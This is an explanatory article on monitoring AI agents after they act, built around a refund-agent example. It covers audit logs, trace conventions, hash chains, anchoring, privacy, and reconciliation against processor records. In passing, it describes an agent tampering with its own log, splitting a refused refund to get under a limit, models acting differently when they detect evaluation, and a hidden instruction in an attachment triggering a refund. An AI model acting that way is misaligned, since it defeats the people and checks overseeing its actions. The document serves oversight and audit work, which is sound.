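# Monitoring AI actions after execution: records, reconciliation, review, drift detection and investigation

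## What happens when an AI agent acts, and what is left to check

Monitoring AI actions after execution means checking, and where necessary correcting, what an AI agent has already done. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation, for example by issuing a refund, altering a database, sending an email or running a program. An action is one tool call by an agent together with its effects on outside systems. This ability to act separates agents from earlier generative AI, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Unlike a wrong answer in a chat window, which a reader can ignore, a wrong payment has already left the account by the time someone reviews it.

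This practice is older than AI agents. Accountants have long compared ledgers with bank statements, and software companies watch their running systems for faults. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces current software monitoring to DevOps, a way of building automated tests into development that was taking hold by 2008. The report adds that software monitoring tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

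Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to issue refunds. The agent makes about 10,000 refunds a month, or roughly one every four minutes around the clock. It can refund up to $200 on its own and needs a supervisor's approval for larger amounts. If an employee spent five minutes checking each refund, the checks would take about 830 hours a month. That is full-time work for about five people, who could issue the refunds themselves without the agent.

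The retailer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, and has given the agent a credential for the payment processor's systems. A permission is the technical access that a credential gives its holder. An action is authorised if a valid grant covers it when it is executed. A grant is a decision, made before the action by someone entitled to make it, that allows the action within a stated scope.

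### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that the headphones in her $240 order arrived broken, and asks for the $180 she paid for them. The retailer's support system stores her message. The retailer's application, the ordinary software around the model, then sends the model her message, standing instructions and a list of tools it may call. Refunds are a standard use for such tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes "issue refunds for a lost order" among its examples.

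The model's output is only text. If it includes a tool call, that text contains the name of a function, its arguments (here, an amount of $180) and an identifier for the call. No money moves until the application reads the call and runs its own code with those arguments. The application then sends the result back to the model under the same identifier, and the model produces either a final reply or more tool calls. The retailer's software can therefore compare the amount with the $200 limit before the code runs.

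Two details of this design affect anyone who checks the refund later. One response can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will, so a single message from a customer could produce two refunds. OpenAI also advises against making the model fill in what the application already knows. In its example, the refund function doesn't take an order number from the model because the code supplies it. A retailer that followed this advice and stored only the model's output could not tell later which order the agent had refunded.

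The application now sends the refund to the payment processor under the retailer's credential, and the processor creates its own record. At Stripe, a large processor, that record has a status (pending, requires action, succeeded, failed or canceled) and a reason from a short list, according to Stripe's *The Refund object*. One of the reasons is "requested by customer", from which an investigator could not learn whether the headphones were ever broken. The retailer's accounting system posts $180 against the sale, and after receiving the processor's result, the model writes to the customer that her refund is on its way.

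That message can turn out wrong even if every system worked. In Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, "refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund, and the customer should have her money after 5 to 10 business days. If she has closed her account, her bank returns the money to Stripe, which puts it back in the retailer's balance. This can take up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Her bank statement may also show no refund, because a partial refund soon after the purchase can appear as a smaller original charge, here $60 instead of $240, according to Stripe's *Where is my customer's refund?*.

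| Step | What remains afterwards | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The customer's message and its time | Retailer's support system; the customer |
| Model output | Text of the tool call, with its identifier | Retailer's application; possibly the company that runs the model |
| Tool call | The request to the processor and the reply | Retailer's application |
| Refund | Refund record with status and reason | Payment processor |
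| Ledger entry | $180 posted against the sale | Retailer's accounting system |
| Message to the customer | Text of the reply | Retailer's support system; the customer |
| Credit | A line on a statement, or a reduced charge | Customer's bank |

The retailer's application can link the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results of one agent run into a trace. For the money itself, the retailer relies on a system of record, such as the payment processor or the ledger, whose data it treats as authoritative. An audit trail is the preserved sequence of records from which someone can later check the actions. NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, but an *audit trail* must also be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from inception to result. A company can log every request its servers receive and still have no audit trail if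 nothing in the entries connects the $180 to the customer's complaint.

No one party in the table has all the records, since the bank never sees the chat and the company that runs the model never sees the ledger. Rao and colleagues report that this problem is general, with developers, hosts and providers each having only partial information about a deployed system. Practitioners at their workshops complained that logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure.

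### Preventive and detective controls

Accountants classify controls by when they operate. The usual American reference is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the "Green Book" that the US Government Accountability Office writes for federal agencies. The Green Book defines a preventive control as one meant to avoid an unintended event before it occurs, and a detective control as one meant to discover the event after it has occurred and correct it in time.

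The $200 limit is a preventive control if the application's code enforces it. Putting the limit in the model's instructions is much weaker, because the model's outputs vary, while the code rejects every unapproved call above $200. Supervisor approval is also preventive, but both controls leave gaps. For example, the agent could refund $180 twice on one order and stay under the limit each time. A nightly search for orders with more than one refund is a detective control because it would find the two refunds the next morning, after they had been issued.

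GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. Where a preventive control would be better but management cannot implement one, GAO says management should make its detective controls stronger and faster. GAO expects such situations to be rare, but they seem closer to the normal case for the refund agent. Software cannot establish whether the headphones were broken, and the retailer bought the agent so that no supervisor would have to look at each request. The retailer could require every customer to return the goods before getting a refund, but it would lose some customers.

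Detection then has to be quick. According to GAO, the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how soon the correction follows. At the refund agent's volume, a fault that affects every refund would affect about 330 refunds if the retailer found it after a day and 10,000 if it waited until the end of the month.

GAO names three objectives for processing transactions, and they apply fairly well to refunds. Completeness means that every refund that occurred is on record. Accuracy means that the data are correct and timely, so that a $180 refund is not recorded as $18. Validity means that each recorded refund occurred, concerns this retailer, and followed the prescribed procedure. Reviewers can check completeness and accuracy largely by comparing figures, but to check validity they also need to know what the procedure was and whether the agent followed it.

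### Monitoring, observability, audit and investigation

People in the field use the terms monitoring, observability, audit and investigation loosely. Monitoring means checking whether the agent is currently working as it should, for example whether the average refund has risen this week. Observability is how well engineers can work out what happened inside a system from the data it produces, such as which change of instructions preceded the rise. An audit is a check of whether a set of past actions met a stated standard, such as whether March's refunds complied with the returns policy, and the auditor should be someone who did not run the system. An investigation is an attempt to find out what happened in a particular case, such as why one customer received $180 twice.

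Not everyone would draw these lines in the same place. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list this among their open questions. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish auditability (whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions) from legibility (whether someone can understand them). A complete trace of forty tool calls may satisfy an auditor but still confuse a supervisor who has to make a decision based on it.

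### Why testing before launch does not suffice

Testing the agent thoroughly before it handles a retailer's money is worthwhile, but it leaves a good deal uncovered. One reason is that an agent given the same instruction twice may do different things. A passed test is therefore evidence of how often the agent succeeds, and it can miss rare faults. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order once in 2,000 times. A test of 500 refunds has a 78% chance of containing no such error, and the live agent will then make about five a month.

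Conditions also change after the test. The retailer may revise its returns policy, or the model's supplier may replace the model with a newer version. Agents that keep information between sessions can change without anyone modifying them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a deployed agent may no longer behave as it did when its owner approved it.

Tests differ from real use because testers work in controlled environments with the cases they thought of, while customers send photographs, sarcasm and forged receipts. The widely used benchmarks also do not measure how a model performs inside a larger workflow. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests and in real use.

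How well do organisations manage the checking that remains? Rao and colleagues set out to collect what practitioners know. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

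- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

A refund agent raises questions under at least the first five. The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all still "nascent". One participant remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another did not know what the plan was once an anomaly turned up. Reliable answers to check against are often late, expensive or missing. For example, it is hard to establish the past condition of a pair of headphones. Operational and compliance monitoring,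 the categories closest to logging and to following rules, took up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature.

Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what people said and from papers that appeared by June 2025, and they did not test any monitoring method themselves. Their report is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but much weaker evidence about how well a given method performs or what tools companies have built since.

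### The order of the work

The retailer has to record each refund before it can do any of the later checks. It can then carry out reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same actions item by item and explaining every difference. This produces exceptions, which are actions or mismatches that a stated rule or score flags for human review. Most of the 10,000 refunds will raise no exception, so the retailer checks these through supervisory sampling, in which people review a chosen subset of actions to judge all of them. An LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's outputs or traces, may do some of the reading.

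Over weeks and months, the retailer watches for drift, a change over time in how the agent behaves or in the cases it receives. Bengio and colleagues insist that this monitoring be independent of the agent and not rely on its reports. When a check reveals a serious problem, investigators attempt a forensic reconstruction, using surviving evidence to establish what happened, in what order and through which component. The retailer contains the fault, reports it where required and repairs the damage. It may later have to produce evidence of all this for a regulator or a court.

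In an emergency, the steps change order. If the agent is paying the same customer every four minutes, the retailer should stop it before investigating, and make sure nobody erases the traces when restarting the software.

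## Recording each action so that it can be checked later

Suppose the agent refunds $180 for the broken headphones, and the retailer's application writes this line to a log file:

`2026-03-14 10:42 refund-agent issue_refund OK`

A reviewer who reads the line in April can tell that an agent called the refund function and received no error, but not how much the agent refunded, on which order, or why. The table shows a fuller record of the same refund and lists, for each field, what nobody could check without it.

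| Field | Fuller record | What nobody can check without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | refund-agent, software version 2.1 | Which agent or version made the refund |
| Principal | The retailer's US store | On whose behalf the agent spent the money |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model release; instructions no. 41 | Whether a new model or new instructions preceded a fault |
| Inputs read | Customer's message, order record, returns policy | Whether the agent had grounds for the refund |
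| Tool | issue_refund, version 5 | Which function ran |
| Full arguments | Order 58213, $180.00, original card | Whether the amount and recipient were right |
| Result | Processor's refund number, "succeeded" | Whether the processor accepted the refund, and which of its records matches |
| Time | 10:42:07.312 UTC | The order of events |
| Retries | Second attempt; the first timed out | Whether the customer received two refunds |
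| Approvals | None; amount below $200 | Whether a supervisor approved a larger refund first |
| Delegation | None; the agent took the request directly | Who passed on the task |
| Policy version | Refund rules no. 7, limit $200 | Which limit applied that day |

The recorded arguments should be the ones that the application actually sent, including any order number that its own code supplied. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores the call the model proposed, the call that ran and the effects in separate fields. If the model proposed $180 and the processor received $1,800, a reviewer can then trace the fault to the application's code.

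The word "approved" in a text field is weak evidence, because any program that can write to the log can write it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. They also store the prompt the approver saw, since a supervisor may have approved a different amount from the one the application sent.

Their recorder leaves out the model's reasoning text. This text varies between suppliers and versions and can expose private information, and a supplier's contract may forbid logging it. The retailer probably loses little, because even with this text a reviewer would still have to compare the model's stated reason with the customer's message.

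The delegation field records who passed authority to whom, and the inputs field records where the content that led to an action came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate graph for each. An investigator needs both fields because a support agent might properly pass a task to the refund agent even though the text that triggered the refund came from an instruction hidden in a customer's attachment.

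### Where to capture the record

Four systems handle a refund and could record it. One of them, the tool gateway, is an optional, separate program that every tool call passes through on its way to an outside system.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and returned; which model answered | Whether any call ran | The provider's staff |
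| Agent software | Inputs, outputs, retries, approvals | Refunds made by other programs | The retailer's engineers; the agent, if it can write to the log |
| Tool gateway | Exact calls and replies, including refused calls | Calls that go around it; most of the agent's inputs | The gateway's administrators |
| Target system | Every refund under the credential, whoever made it | The customer's message, the model, the approval | The payment processor's staff |

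The agent software can keep the most detailed record, but the agent can also interfere most easily with records kept there. An agent that can run code may be able to reach its own log file. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, allows agents to write their own records only at the two lowest of five trust levels, and asks them to declare that they do so. At higher levels, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write the records and sign them with its own key.

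Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is a fair point about the agent, but the retailer owns the gateway and may have its own reasons to alter a record in a dispute with a customer. The payment processor's copy is then better evidence because the retailer can't edit it.

The retailer needs records from at least two of these places, linked by a shared identifier, to see both the reason for a refund and its effect. If the processor's refund request has a field for the retailer's own reference, the retailer should put the tool call's identifier there.

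### Traces, spans and common formats

Engineers usually divide a trace into spans. A span describes one step with a start and an end, such as a model call or a tool execution, and includes the identifier of the step that started it. In the headphones example, one span covers the agent's whole run. It contains a span for the model call that requested the refund, one for each of the two attempts to execute the refund, and one for the model call that wrote the reply to the customer.

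A reviewer can use such a trace to quickly see the order and duration of the steps. However, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. For example, a trace may show that the application fetched the returns policy before the refund, but not whether the policy influenced the model's output.

If every supplier uses its own names for these details, a retailer that switches supplier has to rewrite its searches. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring data, publishes common names in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They cover the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model that the application requested and the model that answered. The two models can differ. In OpenTelemetry's examples, an application requests "gpt-4" and receives an answer from "gpt-4-0613".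 A retailer that stored only the requested name could fail to notice that its supplier had changed the model.

Under the conventions, a trace includes the standing instructions and the messages only if the retailer turns them on, so a default trace may not contain the customer's complaint. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, also documents attributes for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result.

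OpenTelemetry has not finished these conventions. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes from version 1.37 to 1.41, which include replacing the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the old name would miss every refund recorded after the change, so the retailer should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

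Sharif's format is at an even earlier stage. It is a single-author individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF's page for its first version listed no publication stream. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif intends it to become a standard. In a rival IETF draft, AGTP-LOG (2026), the log's operator signs every entry so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. Under another IETF draft, each system involved in an action would generate its own audit records and pass on a shared context.

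The August version of Sharif's draft adds a field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Systems that EU law classes as high-risk must write one record of the decision before each payment and another of the result after it. This would help any retailer, because if the application crashes in between, the first record survives and staff know to check the processor for a possible refund. However, the field's accuracy depends on the software that fills it in. The draft forbids labelling a late record as an early one, but a checker could not detect this from the record alone.

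### Measuring whether a record is good enough

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an audit should reach and work back to the evidence it needs. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each part corresponds to one of five dimensions of auditability:

- action recoverability (s): what did the agent do?
- lifecycle coverage (c): in what context did it act?
- policy checkability (ν): did the action comply with a stated rule?
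- responsibility attribution (r): which component, or chain of components, was responsible?
- evidence integrity (σ): what protects the record from alteration?

They measure action recoverability with two numbers. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions for which at least one field survives. Record fidelity (RF) measures how much detail the recorded actions have:

ACR = recorded relevant actions / all relevant actions

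RF = average over recorded actions of (needed fields recorded / needed fields)

If the agent made 10,000 refunds in March and the log has 9,900 of them, the coverage rate is 0.99. If a reviewer needs five fields to reconstruct a refund (order, amount, recipient, time and result) and the log has only the time and the result, fidelity is 0.4. The one-line log entry for the headphones would count in full towards coverage but score poorly on fidelity. To calculate coverage, the retailer has to get the total number of refunds from another source, such as the payment processor, because the log doesn't contain the 100 missing ones.

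Lifecycle coverage means recording the phases of a run, such as a refused attempt, an approval or a retry. In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a human approves it. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the check. Similarly, the refund agent could make two refunds of $120 after the application refuses one of $240. A log of successful calls would contain two refunds within the limit and nothing to connect them with the refusal.

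Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that appear in the record, and gap burden is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. If a log lacks one of ten phases, its coverage is 0.9 whether the missing phase had one step or 1,000, but its gap burden is one step in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Neither measure solves the more basic problem of telling whether a missing phase took place. If the record contains no approval phase, perhaps nobody approved the refund, or perhaps nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

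The main measure for responsibility is the share of actions whose records contain the whole chain from the component that made the call back to the person or organisation that started the task.

#### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to rules that a machine can check, which they call structural policies. Given a record, such a rule has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if at least one field it requires is missing from the record of every step in the run that could help to decide it.

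To decide the rule, an auditor needs every field in F from the combined records of the steps in S. One of those fields appears in none of the records, so the auditor can't decide the rule.

The retailer requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $200 before the agent issues it. To check a $240 refund, an auditor needs the amount, the approval, and the times of the approval and the refund. If the log has no field for approvals, and no other record of them exists, the auditor can't tell whether any refund above $200 complied. Logging more refunds in the same format would not help. The auditor can still check the headphone refund, because that requires only the amount.

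The same gap affects every other rule that depends on approvals, such as a ban on supervisors approving refunds to their own relatives. If 4 of the retailer's 20 rules involve approvals, at most 16 are decidable. The paper also measures the share of rules that are decidable, which here is at most 0.8.

Nian and colleagues concede that the proposition is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". In practice, it means the retailer should write down its rules before it chooses a log format, because investigators can only partly make up for missing logs later. The proposition doesn't cover questions that no machine-checkable rule expresses, such as whether the headphones were really broken.

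The framework is largely untested. Nian and colleagues have not used it to run a complete audit of a real system, and they do not say what level of coverage or fidelity is sufficient. Their evidence that agent software is badly prepared for audits is indirect, because they use security problems as a proxy for poor records. They scanned six open-source projects with their own tool and found 617 security problems, 64% of them in tool functions that accept unchecked input from a model. This count may be too high. When they scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, the automated triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected that project's intentional design.

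#### What the recording costs in time

Nian and colleagues argue that detailed records slow an agent down too little for customers to notice, since a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. In Aegis, a firewall that some of them built, checking each tool call and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Aegis intercepts each call before it runs, extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of danger and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record.

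The 8.3 milliseconds is therefore the time taken by a preventive control that also keeps records, and a recorder alone should need less. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their recorder, less than a hundredth as much. The two groups tested different systems on different tasks, but the gap suggests that Aegis spends most of its time on interception and checks. The firewall can also stop harmless calls. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

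### Hash chains

A detailed record is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which for the widely used SHA-256 is 64 hexadecimal characters. If one character of the data changes, so does the value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. The chain follows one formula:

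h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry in the log, and h(i) is the value that the logging software stores next to it.

1. The software starts from a fixed value, h(0).
2. When the first entry arrives, say "refund $180, order 58213", the software hashes h(0) together with the entry and stores the result as h(1).
3. It hashes h(1) together with the second entry to get h(2), which therefore depends on both entries.
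4. It continues in this way, so every value depends on all the entries up to that point.
5. An auditor later repeats the calculation from h(0) and compares the results with the stored values.

If an employee changes the first entry from $180 to $80, the h(1) that the auditor computes won't match the stored one. If the employee replaces h(1) as well, the mismatch moves to h(2), and so on down the chain. The comparison also shows whether someone has inserted or moved an entry, or deleted one from the middle.

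The auditor must hash exactly the same bytes as the logging software did. If one program writes "180.0" and the other writes "180.00", the hashes will differ even though nobody has altered the record. Sharif's draft therefore prescribes a standard way of writing out each record. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format because they consider JSON, the text format used in Sharif's draft, too ambiguous about numbers and field order.

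A hash chain reveals later edits, but it has four important gaps:

- Events that nobody recorded: if the agent issues a refund through a route without logging, the chain has no hole where the entry should be. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.
- False entries: if the software records $180 after sending $1,800, the false figure passes every check.
- A missing tail: if someone deletes the last 20 entries, the remaining chain is still valid. Only a person who holds a later value can notice.
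- A full rewrite: someone who controls the log can change an entry and recalculate every value after it.

At five entries per refund, the retailer produces about 50,000 entries a month. The first version of the Sharif draft estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, an insider could rewrite a month's chain in under six seconds.

### Signatures and outside anchors

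A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite a record without detection. The signer uses a private key to produce a value from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who changes a record but lacks the private key can't produce a valid new signature. Sharif estimates that signing takes about 1 to 2 milliseconds per record. The agent should not have access to the private key, because it could then sign false records.

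Nian and colleagues rank log integrity in four levels: no protection (level 0), append-only storage (level 1), a hash chain (level 2) and signatures (level 3). Even at level 3, the retailer can rewrite its log and sign the new version if it holds the signing key. A signature added to old records later shows only that nobody has changed them since they were signed.

The retailer can make its own rewrites detectable by regularly giving the latest chain value to an outsider, which is called anchoring. If the retailer sends its auditor h(5000) on Monday and rewrites entry 4,000 on Tuesday, the new chain will not produce the value the auditor holds. Anchoring also exposes entries missing from the end of the log, but only those covered by the last anchor.

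Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their records on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily change. To save money, they combine events in batches of, for example, 100. The software hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. It hashes this root together with the value published for the previous batch, and publishes the result. Someone can then show that a refund was in the batch using that refund's record and about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 events.

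With batches of 100, they estimated a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, based on fees measured on a test network. Each event took 512 bytes of storage. The retailer's 50,000 events would cost about $1.15 a month to anchor and take up about 26 megabytes. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without false alarms. That result is expected from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

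An intruder who takes over the machine can still rewrite any entries made since the last anchor. At the retailer's volume, that can be about an hour and a half of entries, the time it takes to fill a batch of 100 events. The intruder can also add false entries after taking over. The blockchain holds only the published hashes, so the retailer needs a separate copy of the log in case the original disappears.

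Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, so most retailers don't need a blockchain for this. Two companies that agree on an auditor in advance can use a timestamping authority, a service that certifies when a piece of data existed, which may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is useful mainly for parties who never agreed on whom to trust.

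### Personal data and secrets in the log

Recording actions in this much detail creates serious privacy and security risks. Full traces of 10,000 refunds a month contain names, addresses, photographs and complaints, and sometimes a password that a customer pasted into the chat or a credential that a tool returned. Engineers who have no access to the customer database may be able to read this data in the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They list possible remedies but don't establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

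One remedy is redaction, or removing sensitive content before storing the record. Honeycomb's documentation describes filtering such data before it reaches Honeycomb's servers. Redaction works well for card numbers and passwords, because reviewers don't need them to judge a refund. But redacting the customer's message can remove the words "arrived broken", which a reviewer needs to check whether the agent had grounds for the refund.

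Sharif's draft goes much further and bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail. The record of a tool call contains a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves. If the retailer later produces the original arguments, an auditor can hash them and check that the hashes match. But if nobody has kept the originals, the auditor can't tell whether a refund was for $180 or $18. The retailer would therefore need to store the raw data in a separate system with access controls, which the draft allows.

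A hash can also fail to hide the content it was computed from. If someone knows all the hashed content except a refund amount between one cent and $200, they can hash all 20,000 possible amounts within seconds and see which one matches. Sharif writes that his content hash cannot be reversed, which is true of the calculation itself, but guessing the amount this way doesn't require reversing it.

Encryption hides the content but keeps it available to anyone with the key. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the chain contains only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, and the software encrypts the full content of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three refunds receives three keys and can't read the other events. This protects customers only as long as the retailer controls which keys it discloses. The software derives all the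 keys in a batch from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every event in that batch.

Restricting access is the simplest measure, and the retailer needs it whatever else it does. A reviewer checking refunds needs the messages and amounts, while an engineer looking for slow responses needs only the times. The retailer can give each of them access to only the data they need, and record who opens a customer's full trace.

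Customers may also ask the retailer to erase their data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can alter. Sharif proposes replacing each deleted record with a tombstone, a new record of when and why the deletion happened. The tombstone contains the original record's hash, so checkers can still follow the chain past it. The retailer could abuse this by erasing the record of an embarrassing refund and claiming that a customer asked for the deletion. An auditor would see that a record had been deleted and should ask to see the customer's request.

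## Reconciling the agent's account with independent records

A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, so the retailer has to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps.

### The matching procedure

A program can do most of this work every night, and people then deal with the differences it finds.

1. Choose the system of record. For refunds this is the payment processor, because it moves the money and doesn't use the agent's log to do so. The retailer should decide this in advance, or staff may later trust whichever record is more convenient.
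2. Fix the period, for example all refunds created between midnight and midnight UTC on 14 March. Both lists must use the same clock and the same event, since a refund created on 14 March may reach the customer on 20 March.
3. Match on a shared key, such as the tool call's identifier if the retailer stored it in the processor's reference field. The program must search in both directions, because a search that starts only from the log can't find refunds missing from the log.
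4. Compare the amount, the target (the order and the card) and the time of each matched pair.
5. Classify each difference: wrong amount, wrong target, only in the log, only at the processor, duplicate, or late.
6. Assign an owner, a named person who has to explain the difference.
7. Close the item once the owner has recorded the cause and the correction, and someone else has checked them.

Without a shared key, the program has to match records by order, amount and approximate time. This works for most refunds but fails when one order has two refunds of the same amount.

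### One day of refunds

On 14 March, the agent's log has 340 refunds and the processor has 342. A manager who compares only these totals sees a difference of two and may blame refunds made around midnight. The item-by-item comparison is less reassuring:

| Result of matching | Agent's log | Processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same refund, same amount | 336 | 336 |
| Same refund, different amount | 2 | 2 |
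| Only in the log | 2 | 0 |
| Only at the processor | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 340 | 342 |

Eight items are wrong, although the totals differ by only two. The two refunds that never happened offset two of the four that nobody logged, and a wrong amount doesn't change the count at all. The owners look into all eight and find these causes:

| Log | Processor | Cause | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
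| $90 | $60 | The code lowered the amount to what was left on the order, after writing the log entry | Engineers log the amount sent |
| $80 | $74 | The code deducted $6 for postage, after writing the log entry | Same |
| $150 | none | The request never reached the processor | Support arranges the refund |
| $120 | failed | The processor could not complete the refund | Support finds another way to pay |
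| none | $60 | The application repeated a refund after losing the first reply | Finance recovers the money or writes it off |
| none | $95 | An employee made the refund by hand with the agent's credential | Security issues separate credentials |
| none | $110 | The logging software was restarting | Engineers add a late entry, marked as late |
| none | $41 | Same | Same |

In this example, the eight items happen to add up to $440 in both records, so comparing dollar totals would have revealed none of them. Only three affect what customers received. Two customers are still waiting for money, and one received $60 too much. The other five are faults in the log or in credential control, which matter because the same faults could hide a more harmful refund later.

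The log contains 338 of the 342 refunds that took place, so its action coverage rate for the day is 98.8%.

### Retries, duplicates and late records

The application sent a request and received no reply for both the duplicate $60 refund and the missing $150 refund, so the two cases looked the same at first. Sending the request again was right for the $150, which had never arrived, but the processor had already paid the $60.

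An idempotency key, a unique value that the application attaches to a request, makes retrying safe. If the processor receives a second request with the same key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. The application has to create the key before its first attempt, store it, and reuse it for every retry.

In an agent system, both the code and the model can retry a request. After a timeout, the model may output a new tool call with a new identifier. If the application builds the idempotency key from that identifier, the processor will treat the retry as a new refund. A key built from the order, the item and the customer's complaint would prevent this, but it could also block a legitimate second payment on the same complaint.

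Two refunds of the same amount on one order can both be correct, for example when a customer bought two $20 mugs and both arrived broken. A program that flags every repeated amount would wrongly flag the second refund. But if the program lets one log entry match several refunds, it will miss the duplicate $60. It should therefore use each record only once and compare item numbers where it has them.

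Some differences disappear without any correction. If the log records a refund at 23:59:58 on 14 March and the processor records it five seconds later, the refund appears only in the log on 14 March and only at the processor on 15 March. The retailer should carry such items forward and try to match them the next day. Staff can easily blame any mismatch on timing, so they should close an item for that reason only when the later record has arrived. If an item is still unmatched after two days, there is probably another cause. Comparisons with bank statements need a longer limit because refunds take longer to reach customers' accounts.

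Even if the log matches the processor's records exactly, there may have been nothing to refund. Accountants address a similar problem with supplier payments through three-way matching. They compare the purchase order, the record of the goods received and the supplier's invoice, and pay if all three agree on item, quantity and price. The retailer can use its order and returns records as the third source. If the log and the processor's records both show a $180 refund but the headphones cost $130, only the three-way match fails. The third record is weaker when customers keep broken goods, because the warehouse then has no return to record.

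### Approved and observed outcomes

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this kind of comparison. Before an execution starts, the approving party sets the approved outcome A, which is the collection of lasting changes it accepts for that execution. The observed outcome E is the collection of changes the execution actually made, according to evidence from the system it changed. Both are multisets, so repeated items count separately and two $60 refunds are not equal to one.

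There are three possible verdicts:

- exact: E is complete, and E = A
- diverged: E is complete, and E ≠ A
- indeterminate: nobody has established that E is complete

"Complete" means that E contains every change the execution made within a stated boundary, and no changes made by anything else.

In their main example, an agent processes invoice 4711, and the application approves one change:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

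The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data change. When the agent's command updates the invoice, the trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved:

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; insert notification 4711}

The command returns success, and the invoice is recorded as paid, as approved. The verdict is still "diverged" because E contains one extra item. A checker has to look beyond the row the agent was asked to change to find that item.

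In another example, the application sends a payment to an outside service and loses the response. The payment may or may not have gone through, so the verdict is "indeterminate". If the application retries, it may pay twice. If it continues as though the payment had succeeded, later tasks may rely on a payment that doesn't exist.

#### What changes when the check comes afterwards

EffectMatch, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, makes the comparison before the changes become final. It runs the agent's command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel together. Audit rules record every write, including those made by triggers. EffectMatch compares these writes with A and commits or cancels the transaction. With invoice 4711, it cancels both writes, and the invoice stays pending. It also saves the verdict so that a program that starts later doesn't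 treat the invoice as paid.

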